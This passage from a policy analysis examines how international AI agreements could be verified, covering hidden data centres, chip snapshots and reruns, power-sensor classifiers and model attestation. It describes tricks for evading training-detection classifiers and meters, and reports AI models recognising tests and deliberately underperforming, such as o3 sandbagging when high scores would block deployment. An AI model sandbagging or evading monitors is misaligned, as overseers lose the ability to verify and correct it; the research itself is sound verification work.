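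Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure rests on Clymer's analysis alone. That analysis shows that people can find sites of this size, but smaller ones may be detectable too. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's limit could be anywhere in that range, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is determined to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

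*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends combining imperfect methods so that each compensates for the others' weaknesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* ranks satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, including national intelligence and reports from staff. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of finding a site, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one found it. The combined chance will be lower if the methods tend to miss the same sites, as satellite images and electricity records do with small ones.

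### What a hidden site could train

How dangerous a hidden site is depends on how fast it could finish a forbidden run. At the rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would need about 29 days for 10^25 FLOP. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
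| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 80 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 800 years |

These totals correspond to the training caps in the proposals compared earlier. A strict cap is much harder to enforce by searching for undeclared sites than a loose one. Breaking the loosest cap within a year would take a site large enough to be hard to hide, but breaking the strictest within a month would take only 1,000 chips, and Clymer's classifier missed a site of about that size.

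If Rahman is right about distributed training, ten sites of 1,000 chips could also do roughly the work of one site of 10,000, with some loss of efficiency, and each would look like an ordinary building. Chip records work better than a search in this case, because 10,000 missing chips leave the same gap in the records whether they are in one building or ten.

### How long covert nuclear programmes stayed hidden

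Governments have decades of experience in looking for secret nuclear facilities, and the delays have been long:

| Programme | Work began | Came to light | Approximate delay | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | Inspections after the Gulf War and a defector |
| Libya, centrifuges | 1997 | 2003 | 6 years | Intelligence on its suppliers and a seized shipment |
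| Syria, reactor at al-Kibar | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Israeli intelligence |
| Iran, enrichment plant at Natanz | 2000 | 2002 | 2 years | An Iranian opposition group |
| Iran, enrichment plant at Fordow | 2006 or 2007 | 2009 | 2 to 3 years | Western intelligence |
| North Korea, enrichment plant at Yongbyon | 2009 | 2010 | 1½ years | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists |

Some starting dates are estimates, and each delay ends when the facility became known beyond a small group of people. Intelligence agencies sometimes knew earlier, as with Fordow. The table leaves out any programme nobody has found, so the true average delay could be longer.

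Satellites had photographed some of these places for years. Foreign analysts constantly watched the nuclear complex that contained the Yongbyon plant, but did not publicly identify the plant until North Korea revealed it. In most of the other cases, the important clue came from people or the supply chain, which supports the emphasis on tracking chips.

Searches for secret nuclear programmes have also produced false alarms. In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri. North Korea let a team inspect the site in May 1999, and the team found an empty tunnel complex. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because it wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had restarted his nuclear programme.

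In every case in the table except North Korea's, the discovery came before the state had a bomb. Slow detection was good enough because enriching uranium or producing plutonium takes years. It would be much less useful against a hidden data centre. In the year and a half that the Yongbyon plant stayed hidden, 10,000 chips could perform nearly 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 20 times a cap of 10^25. This comparison slightly understates the time searchers would have to find a data centre, because the nuclear delays include construction and a large data centre also takes time to build. Epoch AI found that the largest sites took between one and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt of power after construction began. But a state might already have a suitable building when it signs, and a site of 10,000 chips is a hundredth of that size.

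### A trial to find the limit

Nobody has published a proper measurement of the smallest AI facility that a capable searcher would find. Governments could commission one now, without a treaty. The organisers would recruit owners of existing AI clusters of roughly 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents and keep their participation secret. A separate team would search a region containing these sites and many thousands of ordinary buildings. The team would have 60 days to submit a list of suspected sites, with the date it identified each one.

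Each band needs enough sites to support a conclusion. If the searchers found all ten sites in a band, their true success rate could still be as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. If they found 29 out of 29, they could claim a rate of at least 90%. The organisers would also have to count false alarms. If searchers wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 buildings, inspectors would be sent to 1,000 buildings by mistake, and that many false accusations might end a real agreement.

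The search team should first use all the records available at home, then repeat the trial in another region using only information a foreign government could obtain. The difference in results would show how much finding American sites depends on American permits. In a final round, the owners would be free to hide their sites. The organisers would publish the sites' sizes and the detection rates but keep the methods secret.

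The adviser could use the result to judge which caps she could defend. If the team reliably found sites of 1,000 chips but needed the full 60 days, a hidden site just below that size could perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. If the team could reliably find only sites of 10,000 chips or more, the figure would be 2 × 10^25. She could then recommend a cap of 10^26 FLOP with some confidence in the search, provided that a model trained with that much compute was still safe. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, she would have to rely mainly on chip records, and should recommend it only if China's factories were open to inspectors and the parties had accounted for nearly every chip sold before the agreement.

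## Checking what declared chips are used for

Even if inspectors had a nearly perfect list of a state's AI chips and knew which building each one was in, the state could still train a forbidden model in a building they visited every month. Checks on use are only a partial answer, since they work only on chips that inspectors monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that such checks can't stop training in a secret data centre.

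### Snapshots, transcripts and reruns

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a procedure that many later designs build on. (Chinchilla was a large language model.) During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory, and it would be very hard to arrive at exactly those weights by any other route. They can therefore serve as a fingerprint of the run. The procedure has five steps:

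1. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the chip's built-in software pauses it, copies the weights in its memory to the operator's storage, and computes a hash of the copy. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server the inspectors trust. If the timing were predictable, the operator could swap in innocent weights just beforehand.
2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run: the data in the order used, the settings, and checkpoints saved along the way. Inspectors receive only hashes of these files.
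3. Inspectors draw chips at random from the register, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. They can do this on site or have the servers brought to a neutral place.
4. For each hash, the operator has to produce the transcript that led to those weights. It loads the transcript into a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Inspectors pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, rerun the training between them, and compare the result with the second checkpoint.
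5. If the results match, programs inside the cluster check the transcript against the rules, for instance by adding up the run's operations, and report only whether it passes.

The comparison has to allow a small difference, because hardware noise makes repeated runs diverge even when the operator is honest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* extends the idea to inference, where inspectors would rerun a sample of the operator's recorded prompts.

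The transcript is the weak point, because a cheater could try to forge one that looks innocent and ends in the same weights. Shavit has no proof that this is impossible, and researchers had already defeated the earlier method from which he takes the reruns. A state would be an even tougher opponent, because it knows the true transcript and might spend more on the forgery than the original run cost.

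One of his remedies is to make the operator commit to its data and settings before the run starts, when it can't yet know which weights a snapshot will record. He doesn't see how to extend this to reinforcement learning in which the model produces its own training data during the run. That kind of training is much more important now than it was in 2023.

### How much to sample

If a share f of the segments in the operator's records is false and inspectors rerun n of them, the chance that they hit at least one false segment is

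1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 reruns have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one. If only 0.1% are false, that chance falls to 26%, and the inspectors would need about 3,000 reruns for 95%.

The formula assumes that inspectors choose segments at random after the operator has handed over its hashes, and that false segments always fail and true ones always pass. If reruns catch only half of the false segments they test, the 95% falls to 78%. If one true segment in a thousand fails because of hardware noise, an honest operator has a 26% chance of coming under suspicion over 300 reruns. Most importantly, the formula assumes that the records cover everything the chips did, since inspectors can't draw segments from work the operator never recorded.

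Shavit therefore samples chips as well. A randomly chosen chip gives the operator away if it took part in the forbidden run and saved a snapshot while doing so. Suppose the operator owns C chips, each performing a operations and saving r snapshots a day, and uses some of them to perform H forbidden operations in T days. The chance that any one chip is incriminating is

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−r × T)),

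and the chance of catching the run by inspecting s chips is 1 − (1 − q)^s, as before.

If an operator has 100,000 H100s and inspectors want to catch a run by the time it reaches 10^24 FLOP, they have to set the threshold at half that, 5 × 10^23 FLOP, because only snapshots saved after the run crosses the threshold are incriminating. The出 second half of the run would occupy 193 chips for a month at full speed. About 95% of those chips would save a snapshot in that time, so q, the share of the operator's chips with an incriminating snapshot, is about 0.18%. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors have to examine about 1,250 chips a month. Shavit estimates that using fewer chips for longer would improve a cheat's chances of escaping detection by less than 5%, because inspectors would have more rounds in which to find an incriminating chip.

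He estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could monitor ten million chips for runs of about 10^25 FLOP. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. His equation gives about 3,000 inspectors for the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world today and the stricter target of 10^24 FLOP. An agency of that size would be large, but it would cost little compared with the chips.

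### The six layers

Shavit's scheme depends on chips that log their own activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, looks for ways to avoid relying on any single mechanism. It describes six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

| Layer | What it observes | Whom the parties have to trust | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
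| Security features in the chip | Code and memory, through the chip's own logs | The chip's designer, manufacturer and suppliers | Tamper-proof designs, a way to check a finished chip against its design, adoption by chipmakers |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The builders of the tap and of the trusted cluster | Suitable taps, and software to show that the traffic fits only the declared work |
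| Analogue sensors, with reruns | Physical signals such as power use | The builders of the sensors, their sealed enclosures and the trusted cluster | Sensors, enclosures, tests for forged records, estimates of the power each job should draw |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Employees to come forward, and their government not to stop them | Little technology, but the effect is uncertain |
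| Interviews | What employees say when questioned | Employees to tell the truth, or to lie badly | Better lie detection, which governments could abuse |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacked systems | Nobody in the other state, though third countries must trust the accuser | Little technology, but the effect is uncertain |

The last three need relatively little preparation, but according to the paper, the first three will probably remain open to circumvention until research and infrastructure make substantial progress. One device, the FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, inside an enclosure that might destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart expect most methods to need years of research, but they thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the FlexHEG in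 under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They wrote that in November 2024, so a project that started at once could have finished by now.

The paper calls the layers "largely independent", which seems too strong. Network taps and analogue sensors both depend on a trusted cluster, so a flaw in it would weaken both. The three layers that rely on people could also fail together if a government gives the work to a few dozen loyal officers.

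The layers are also designed to catch only efforts that use thousands of chips for several months. At the rate used in earlier examples, 2,000 chips running for 60 days would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the strictest proposed cap. A state could therefore break that cap with an effort too small for the layers to catch reliably.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Reruns can show that the declared work took place. They can't show that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors also need a kind of bookkeeping:

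unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of verified work.

Scher and Thiergart would first exclude sites that can't support a large training run, then ask each remaining one to show that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. For a site of 100,000 chips, at the same rate of useful work as before, the gap could hide the following:

| Share unexplained | Hidden work in a month | Hidden work in a year |
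|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1% | 1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 0.1% | 1 × 10^23 FLOP | 1 × 10^24 FLOP |

A 1% gap in the accounts, which would please a financial auditor, is enough here to reach the strictest cap every month. The yearly column is more worrying, because a gap that inspectors tolerate keeps adding up, whereas random sampling gives them a new chance each month to detect a violation.

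Scher and Thiergart consider the whole task difficult. They call the trusted cluster "a tall order" and think many of the alternatives would be hard to defend against a determined state. In particular, they doubt that inspectors could classify a chip's work from outside signals such as power use, unless the inspectors had temporary access to the code to learn what permitted work looks like. Three prototypes from 2026 are relevant to that doubt.

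### Telling training from inference

During inference, data passes through the model once. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation, and then updates the weights. These extra steps change how the chip uses power and memory in ways that instruments can detect.

The cheapest way to check what a chip is used for is to read the counters already built into it. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, in machines with up to eight chips, and built a classifier to recognise AI training. It was right 98.2% of the time and mistook 3.06% of other work for training.

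They then spent five rounds trying to evade the classifier. In one trick, the cheater ran a copy of the classifier, trained until that copy began to flag the activity, and switched to other work until the flagging stopped. The final round's tricks evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining on some of them, it caught the kinds it still hadn't seen 43% to 87% of the time. It was much better at detecting training spread over several chips, at 99.6% or more, and a forbidden run would need many chips. But these results hold only if the operator can't falsify the counters, and the operator controls the software that reads them.

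In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Their classifier used five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other jobs to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also disguised training in four ways, and the classifier caught three of these at least 99% of the time without having been trained on them.

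The fourth disguise was to train only a small set of added weights and hide those updates among ordinary inference. Detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, but rose to at least 98% with an added rule that detects the brief dip in power as the weights update. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model, a slowdown that a state with spare chips could accept.

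Both classifiers learn from examples of training, so they can miss training that is disguised in a new way. The detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. On one H200 running a small model, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time.

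This is the temporary access that Scher and Thiergart had in mind, but it shifts the operator's opportunity to cheat to the session when inspectors record the declared work. If the operator slips some training into the recording, the detector will treat that training as normal. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from about 28 minutes of recordings. Adding a minute and a half of training made the detector miss the hidden training that most resembled inference, and it raised no extra alarms. Testing the detector with ordinary training would not reveal the tampering, because the detector still caught ordinary training. Inspectors have to control the recording session, then test the detector with disguised training that looks as much like the declared work as possible.

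The detector also flags harmless work that nobody declared. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but doesn't prove a breach.

At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site of 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in a month needs about 1,000 chips training together. But if an operator starts serving a new model before inspectors have recorded it, a large share of the site's chips could set off alarms at once. An operator who wanted to cheat might learn to train on those days. The three prototypes used only one to eight chips per machine, so they don't show how well pooling alarms across chips would work.

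Scher and Thiergart's preferred method, which requires no classification, is to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. An answer to a user is a few kilobytes of text. In ordinary training, chips have to exchange updates to the whole model repeatedly, and one set of updates for a very large model can take up terabytes. The connections between groups could therefore be fast enough for inference but far too slow for ordinary training across groups. Inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see the code, and the hardware would require only small changes to existing technology.

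The idea works better for loose caps than for strict ones, because a single group of 128 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP on its own in about seven and a half months. Training methods that exchange less data also make it less effective. So does reinforcement learning, because many isolated groups could generate attempts at a problem, which looks like inference, and send them as text to one group that does the learning.

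### How much work a power meter can miss

Besides recognising training, an outside sensor can be used to estimate how much computation took place, since every operation uses energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much computation could be hidden even if the meter were perfectly accurate. They measured how much energy operations use on Nvidia A100 chips.

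The difficulty is that operations vary in how much energy they use. In the 16-bit format common in AI, an operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. A hidden operation in a simpler 8-bit format could use as little as 0.51 picojoules. An operator can run its declared work with as little energy as possible, let the inspectors assume it used much more, and use the difference to run about two hidden operations for each declared one.

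Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free. If h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, the upper limit on hidden work, as a share of that capacity, is the smaller of

2.14 × h + 0.26 and 2 × (1 − h).

The first expression is the energy limit, where 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The second is the time limit, where the 2 appears because 8-bit operations run twice as fast. The worst case for inspectors is h = 0.42, where both give 1.16. Based on the meter readings alone, a machine declared to be 42% busy could be doing more hidden work than its entire declared capacity. This is a cautious upper bound, since a cheat may not be able to push every quantity to its limit at once, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hides at least 0.41.

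With additional restrictions, including reruns of the declared work under known operating conditions, the limit falls to 0.059. This almost twentyfold improvement is a strong argument for pairing meters with reruns, but the limit is still too high to enforce a strict cap. If it held for 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, the hidden 5.9% would come to about 1.5 × 10^25 operations a month.

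### Keeping commercial and military secrets

Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors see hashes and a verdict, an arrangement that is the software counterpart of the information barriers in warhead inspections. The weights and training data still pass through the trusted cluster, so a thief who compromised it could collect them from every company under inspection. A network tap has the same problem because it intercepts everything the chips send one another.

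A current probe collects much less, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used similar physical signals to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. Their own classifier worked almost as well when they kept only one in every 256 measurements, so inspectors could use a much slower probe, which might give someone trying to steal the model less useful data. Researchers should test whether a slower probe protects the model.

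Military sites are harder to check because a defence ministry may refuse to disclose what its chips are doing, even in hashed form. It would have reasonable technical grounds for refusing. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell from a chip whether it is training a neural network or, for example, modelling the climate, and expected that some chips would have to be exempt until someone finds one. But ten thousand exempt chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month, so the parties couldn't credibly promise a lower cap if they exempted that many. They could instead divide military chips into small, isolated groups, which would limit large training runs without revealing what the chips are doing.

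### A rival's chips, and old ones

Any check that relies on a chip's own logs requires trust in whoever designed and made the chip. Beijing would have to believe that an American chipmaker hadn't given Washington a way to switch the logging off, and Washington would have to believe that Huawei hadn't given Beijing one. Shavit recommends open designs for the security components, which both sides could examine for hidden flaws. The factory might not have followed the design, so engineers would also need a way to scan a finished chip and compare it with the design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this among the unsolved problems.

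Shavit also assumes that an owner with unlimited time can defeat a chip's defences. He relies on the physical damage this usually leaves, which inspectors could find later.

Devices outside the chip look better for rival governments, which can build and vet them together. But they don't completely remove the problem of trust. A trusted cluster has to reproduce training done on the operator's chips, so it needs compatible chips, and at least one side may distrust their maker.

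AI chips already sold pose a simpler problem. In 2023 Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of them, many without the security features his scheme needs, and hoped they would matter less as newer chips outperformed them. Many more have been sold since. The parties could replace these chips, fit them with probes or a FlexHEG, or switch them off. If probes work at scale, they are the most attractive option, because a current clamp fits an old chip as easily as a new one.

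### What inspectors could do before the research is finished

Switching chips off needs no new technology and reveals no code, and seals and cameras can show that the chips stay off. The drawback is losing the work they would have done. At 2025 prices, 100,000 idle H100s are worth about $3 billion.

Resident inspectors with access to the code would let the chips keep working, and governments could send them as soon as they agreed to. Scher and Thiergart stress that such access can often substitute for missing technology, but it also puts a rival's experts close to the site's most valuable files. Bandwidth limits require moderate access and cause moderate losses. Probes combined with reruns would disturb the owner least, but they are the furthest from being ready.

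An agreement could combine all of these approaches, with each state choosing which chips to put under full checks, isolate in small groups or switch off. States could move chips to a less burdensome category as the methods improved. Shavit similarly proposes rewarding operators for placing a growing share of their chips under monitoring.

To find out how soon that could happen, governments should pay for a trial on a working cluster of about 1,000 chips, with probes, reruns and a hostile team allowed to interfere with the recordings of declared work. The most important result would be the share of chip-hours the inspectors can't explain. If they get it down to 0.1% and could do the same at a site of 100,000 chips, hidden work there could reach about 10^24 FLOP a year, and the adviser could begin to defend a cap near that level while the chips keep running. If the share stays near 5%, hidden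 work could reach 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year. She should then tell her government that any cap below about 10^26 FLOP would require isolating the chips in small groups, switching them off or letting a rival's inspectors read the code.

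## Checking claims about a model

Checks on chips can show how much computation took place, but not what the resulting model can do. The parties need to know the model's capabilities wherever a rule depends on them, such as a rule that lets inspectors pause a training run because a checkpoint looks dangerous.

Suppose Washington tells Beijing that a new American model can't carry out AI research unaided, and offers a test result as proof. Beijing has to believe four separate claims before that result is worth much:

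| Claim | Evidence a rival might accept | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| This is the model we deployed | Matching fingerprints of the tested model and the running one, from hardware both sides trust | Whether a different model is running elsewhere |
| It was tested properly | A signed record of the test, or inspectors in the room | Whether the test was a good one |
| It cannot do the forbidden thing | Failure by capable testers who were free to retrain the model and add tools | Methods nobody has tried yet |
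| No other copies exist | Monitoring of the weights from the start of training | Copies that escaped the monitoring |

Engineers know roughly how to check a model's identity and how a test was run, but nobody knows how to prove that a model lacks an ability or that no other copy of it exists.

### What a fingerprint proves

In the widely used SHA-256 version, a cryptographic hash, the short fingerprint of a file, is a string of 64 characters. Because the string doesn't reveal the weights, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches it, a company can use it to commit itself to a model without showing it. It sends Beijing the 64 characters on Monday. A month later, inspectors compute the hash of the model in front of them, and if the strings match, this is Monday's model. The company can't have swapped in a weaker one after learning what the test would be. (One small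 cost is that a thief who has the string can use it to convince a buyer that stolen weights are genuine.)

Matching fingerprints show only that two files are the same. The company could fingerprint a harmless model and bring it to the test while running a stronger one for its customers or the army. To rule that out, the second fingerprint has to come from the machine that runs the model for those users, and from a part of that machine the company can't tamper with.

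A model's behavior also depends on the surrounding software as well as its weights. That software gives the model instructions and tools, such as a search engine, and sets how many attempts it makes. Scher and Thiergart would therefore hash the model's code along with its weights, but developers update that code often, and every update changes the hash. In 2024, developers also often changed a model after outside testers saw it and before customers received it. A tamper-proof record of changes could show that one model differs from another by only a few edits, which would help with routine updates. But a small edit can matter a great deal, since a short round of further training can remove a model's refusals.

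### Testing a model without handing it over

Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for testing a rival's model: the testers must have the right model, the test must not expose either side's secrets, and it must measure what it is supposed to measure. They regard confirming the model's identity and protecting secrets as narrow engineering problems, and developing good measurements as a long scientific effort.

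For identity and secrecy, they would use a trusted execution environment, a sealed section of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. A test could run like this:

1. Both governments read and approve the test software.
2. The company loads its encrypted weights into the sealed section, and the testers load their encrypted questions. Neither side sees the other's file.
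3. The chip runs the test, hashes the weights and the code, and signs the hashes with a secret key built into the chip.
4. The company runs its deployed model in another sealed section, which produces its own signed hashes. Inspectors compare the two sets.

Inspectors could also link the model to a declared training run by rerunning parts of that run, as in Shavit's procedure, and then hashing the company's own final checkpoint.

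In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered this nearly solved in principle and one to four years from being ready. The chip was the doubtful part. Nvidia's H100 offered a sealed mode for only one chip at a time, and one chip is far too small for a two-terabyte model. Nvidia also had not designed the H100 to resist advanced physical attack, which a government that controls the building would have plenty of time to carry out.

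*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a small prototype built on Amazon's hardware. The prototype publishes a signed record that ties the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the score. A user of the finished service can get a similar signature with each answer, as evidence that it came from the tested model. The prototype ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics chip. That is fast enough for a few hundred short questions, but a long research task in which an agent writes ten million tokens would take 63 days, compared with about 14 hours on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in protection to reduce the extra cost to about fivefold.

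The model also had to be compressed to fit into the sealed section. The compressed version answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the graphics chip, which could also take in longer texts. Inspectors who tested only a compressed copy might therefore conclude that a model was safely below a limit when the full version was not.

Both sides have to trust the hardware's maker, and Beijing is unlikely to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on a result it believes. Beijing could rely on the result from a Chinese chip. But the American company would then be loading its weights, its most valuable file, onto a rival's hardware, and a single flawed chip is enough to leak them. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, and using several makers'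 chips makes it worse for the company.

Governments could use cruder methods in the meantime. Inspectors could watch the developer's researchers run a test, or repeat the test on the public service and compare the scores. Scher and Thiergart also mention stealing the model and testing it domestically. They give self-reported results very little weight. None of these methods rules out a stronger model that a state has kept secret. Intelligence agencies could look for such a model's effects on the economy or the armed forces, but two of its most likely uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect.

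### Why an honest test can miss an ability

Tests can show that a model has an ability much more conclusively than they can show that it lacks one. If a model fails a task 300 times out of 300, its true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an owner who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Attempts are easy to repeat with software, so a claim that a model "cannot" do a task has to mean something like "it fails within a stated number of attempts".

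The 300 failures are also weak evidence of what better testers would find. The current testers may lack time or access, the best technique may not exist yet, or the developer may have trained the model to do badly unless it receives a password. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out everything a sufficiently advanced system can do. Testers who can retrain the model have a better chance than those who can only ask it questions, but retraining requires far more access, and open-ended experiments are hard to do on a sealed chip that runs only approved code.

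Even an apparent success needs checking. The US standards institute NIST warns that when a model solves a task in a way the test's designers did not intend, the test may not measure what they think it does. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered one score on a web-research test from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more unintended solutions. That difference is too small to matter to someone choosing a product, but under a treaty with a threshold of 83.8%, the original score would have led to a false accusation.

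A sound test result can also become outdated. If the company trains the model further, the fingerprint changes and inspectors can demand a new test. But adding tools does not change the weights, so a model that failed to design a molecule unaided might later succeed with specialist software, and its fingerprint would still match. A treaty should therefore require testers to use the best tools available and a stated amount of further training, and should set an expiry date for each result. Six months would be a reasonable start, because methods improve quickly.

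### Models that recognise a test

Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that during part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, the share of alignment test samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This happened before any safety training, and none of the training used alignment tests.

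*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a follow-up on OpenAI's alignment blog, reports that this kind of awareness stayed at zero on capability tests. So the well-known figure is not evidence that the model was hiding abilities.

A more worrying result for a treaty comes from a question-and-answer test in the same post, in which researchers told the model that a high score would block its deployment. The finished o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% late in its capability training. Awareness of the test also grew during that training, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment. A treaty that pauses models for scoring too high would create the same incentive as the original rule.

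Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Because the models were asked directly, Li and colleagues treat the score as an upper limit on what a model notices unprompted, assuming that it answers honestly.

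It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. In hazardous tasks where the reasoning was visible, models seemed to suspect a test in 19% of single-exchange episodes and 6% of episodes where they kept acting and observing the results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference and appeared in a fifth of episodes, the test would report a rate of 36% instead of 39%, a modest error that would grow to 15 percentage points if the model always recognised the test. *SayDo* finds no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model suspected a test, guessed that the testers wanted a hazardous pour, and went ahead with it.

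Researchers can test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by suppressing the internal activity associated with that recognition. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and saw modest increases in some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may use the same clues to recognise real misuse, in which case suppressing them would make it look worse than it is. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that the later model more often mentioned being tested than its recent predecessors did, though one measure showed the opposite.

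A model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. In a test that tempts models to falsify logs, the share of samples in which o3 reasoned about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between late capability training and release, while its rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing such thoughts down. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. For a treaty, the useful kind to measure is awareness that changes the model's behaviour. Inspectors should compare test results with samples of the model's real work, though companies will be reluctant to share those samples because they belong to customers.

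### Deletion, theft and open release

A company can prove that it has a model's weights by running the model, but it has no corresponding way to prove that it has no copy of them. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched the United States and the Soviet Union destroy 2,692 missiles, and each missile destroyed left one fewer in existence. An American company could likewise invite Chinese inspectors to watch it wipe a model's weights and shred the drives. The inspectors would know that those drives no longer held the weights, but not whether another drive held a copy.

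The best substitute is a record of where the weights have been since training began. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strict enough to keep the weights inside one data centre. If the site's outgoing connection carried only one megabyte a second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take 23 days, although an employee could still carry out a copy on a drive. They also consider encrypting the weights so that only certain chips can read them. A more speculative idea is to run a small part of every computation at a monitored site, so that a stolen copy would be useless without that part. These measures don't help with models that existed before monitoring began.

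A hidden copy of a model still needs chips to run. Sixteen H200s have enough memory to hold a two-terabyte model, and a site that small is almost impossible to find from outside. But it could do only a small amount of work, so controls on chips limit the damage even when nobody can count the copies. The value of deleting a model also depends on these controls, because a company that keeps its data and code could recreate the model in ninety days with the 20,000 chips in the earlier training example.

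If a model has been stolen, a government can honestly say that no other copies exist and be wrong. In May 2026 Bessent said that the United States and China would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Both governments would benefit from that, but it doesn't address the possibility that they steal from each other. An agreement should at least oblige a state to report a theft, since the other parties' assumptions about who has the model would no longer hold.

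A developer that releases a model openly chooses to give up control of it. Xi Jinping has promoted open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Publishing the weights makes a model's identity easy to check and lets any government test it without asking permission. But nobody can recall the copies, and users can retrain them. Governments should therefore apply the strictest tests before release, and assume that the most capable hostile user will have the model indefinitely.

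### What governments have tested together

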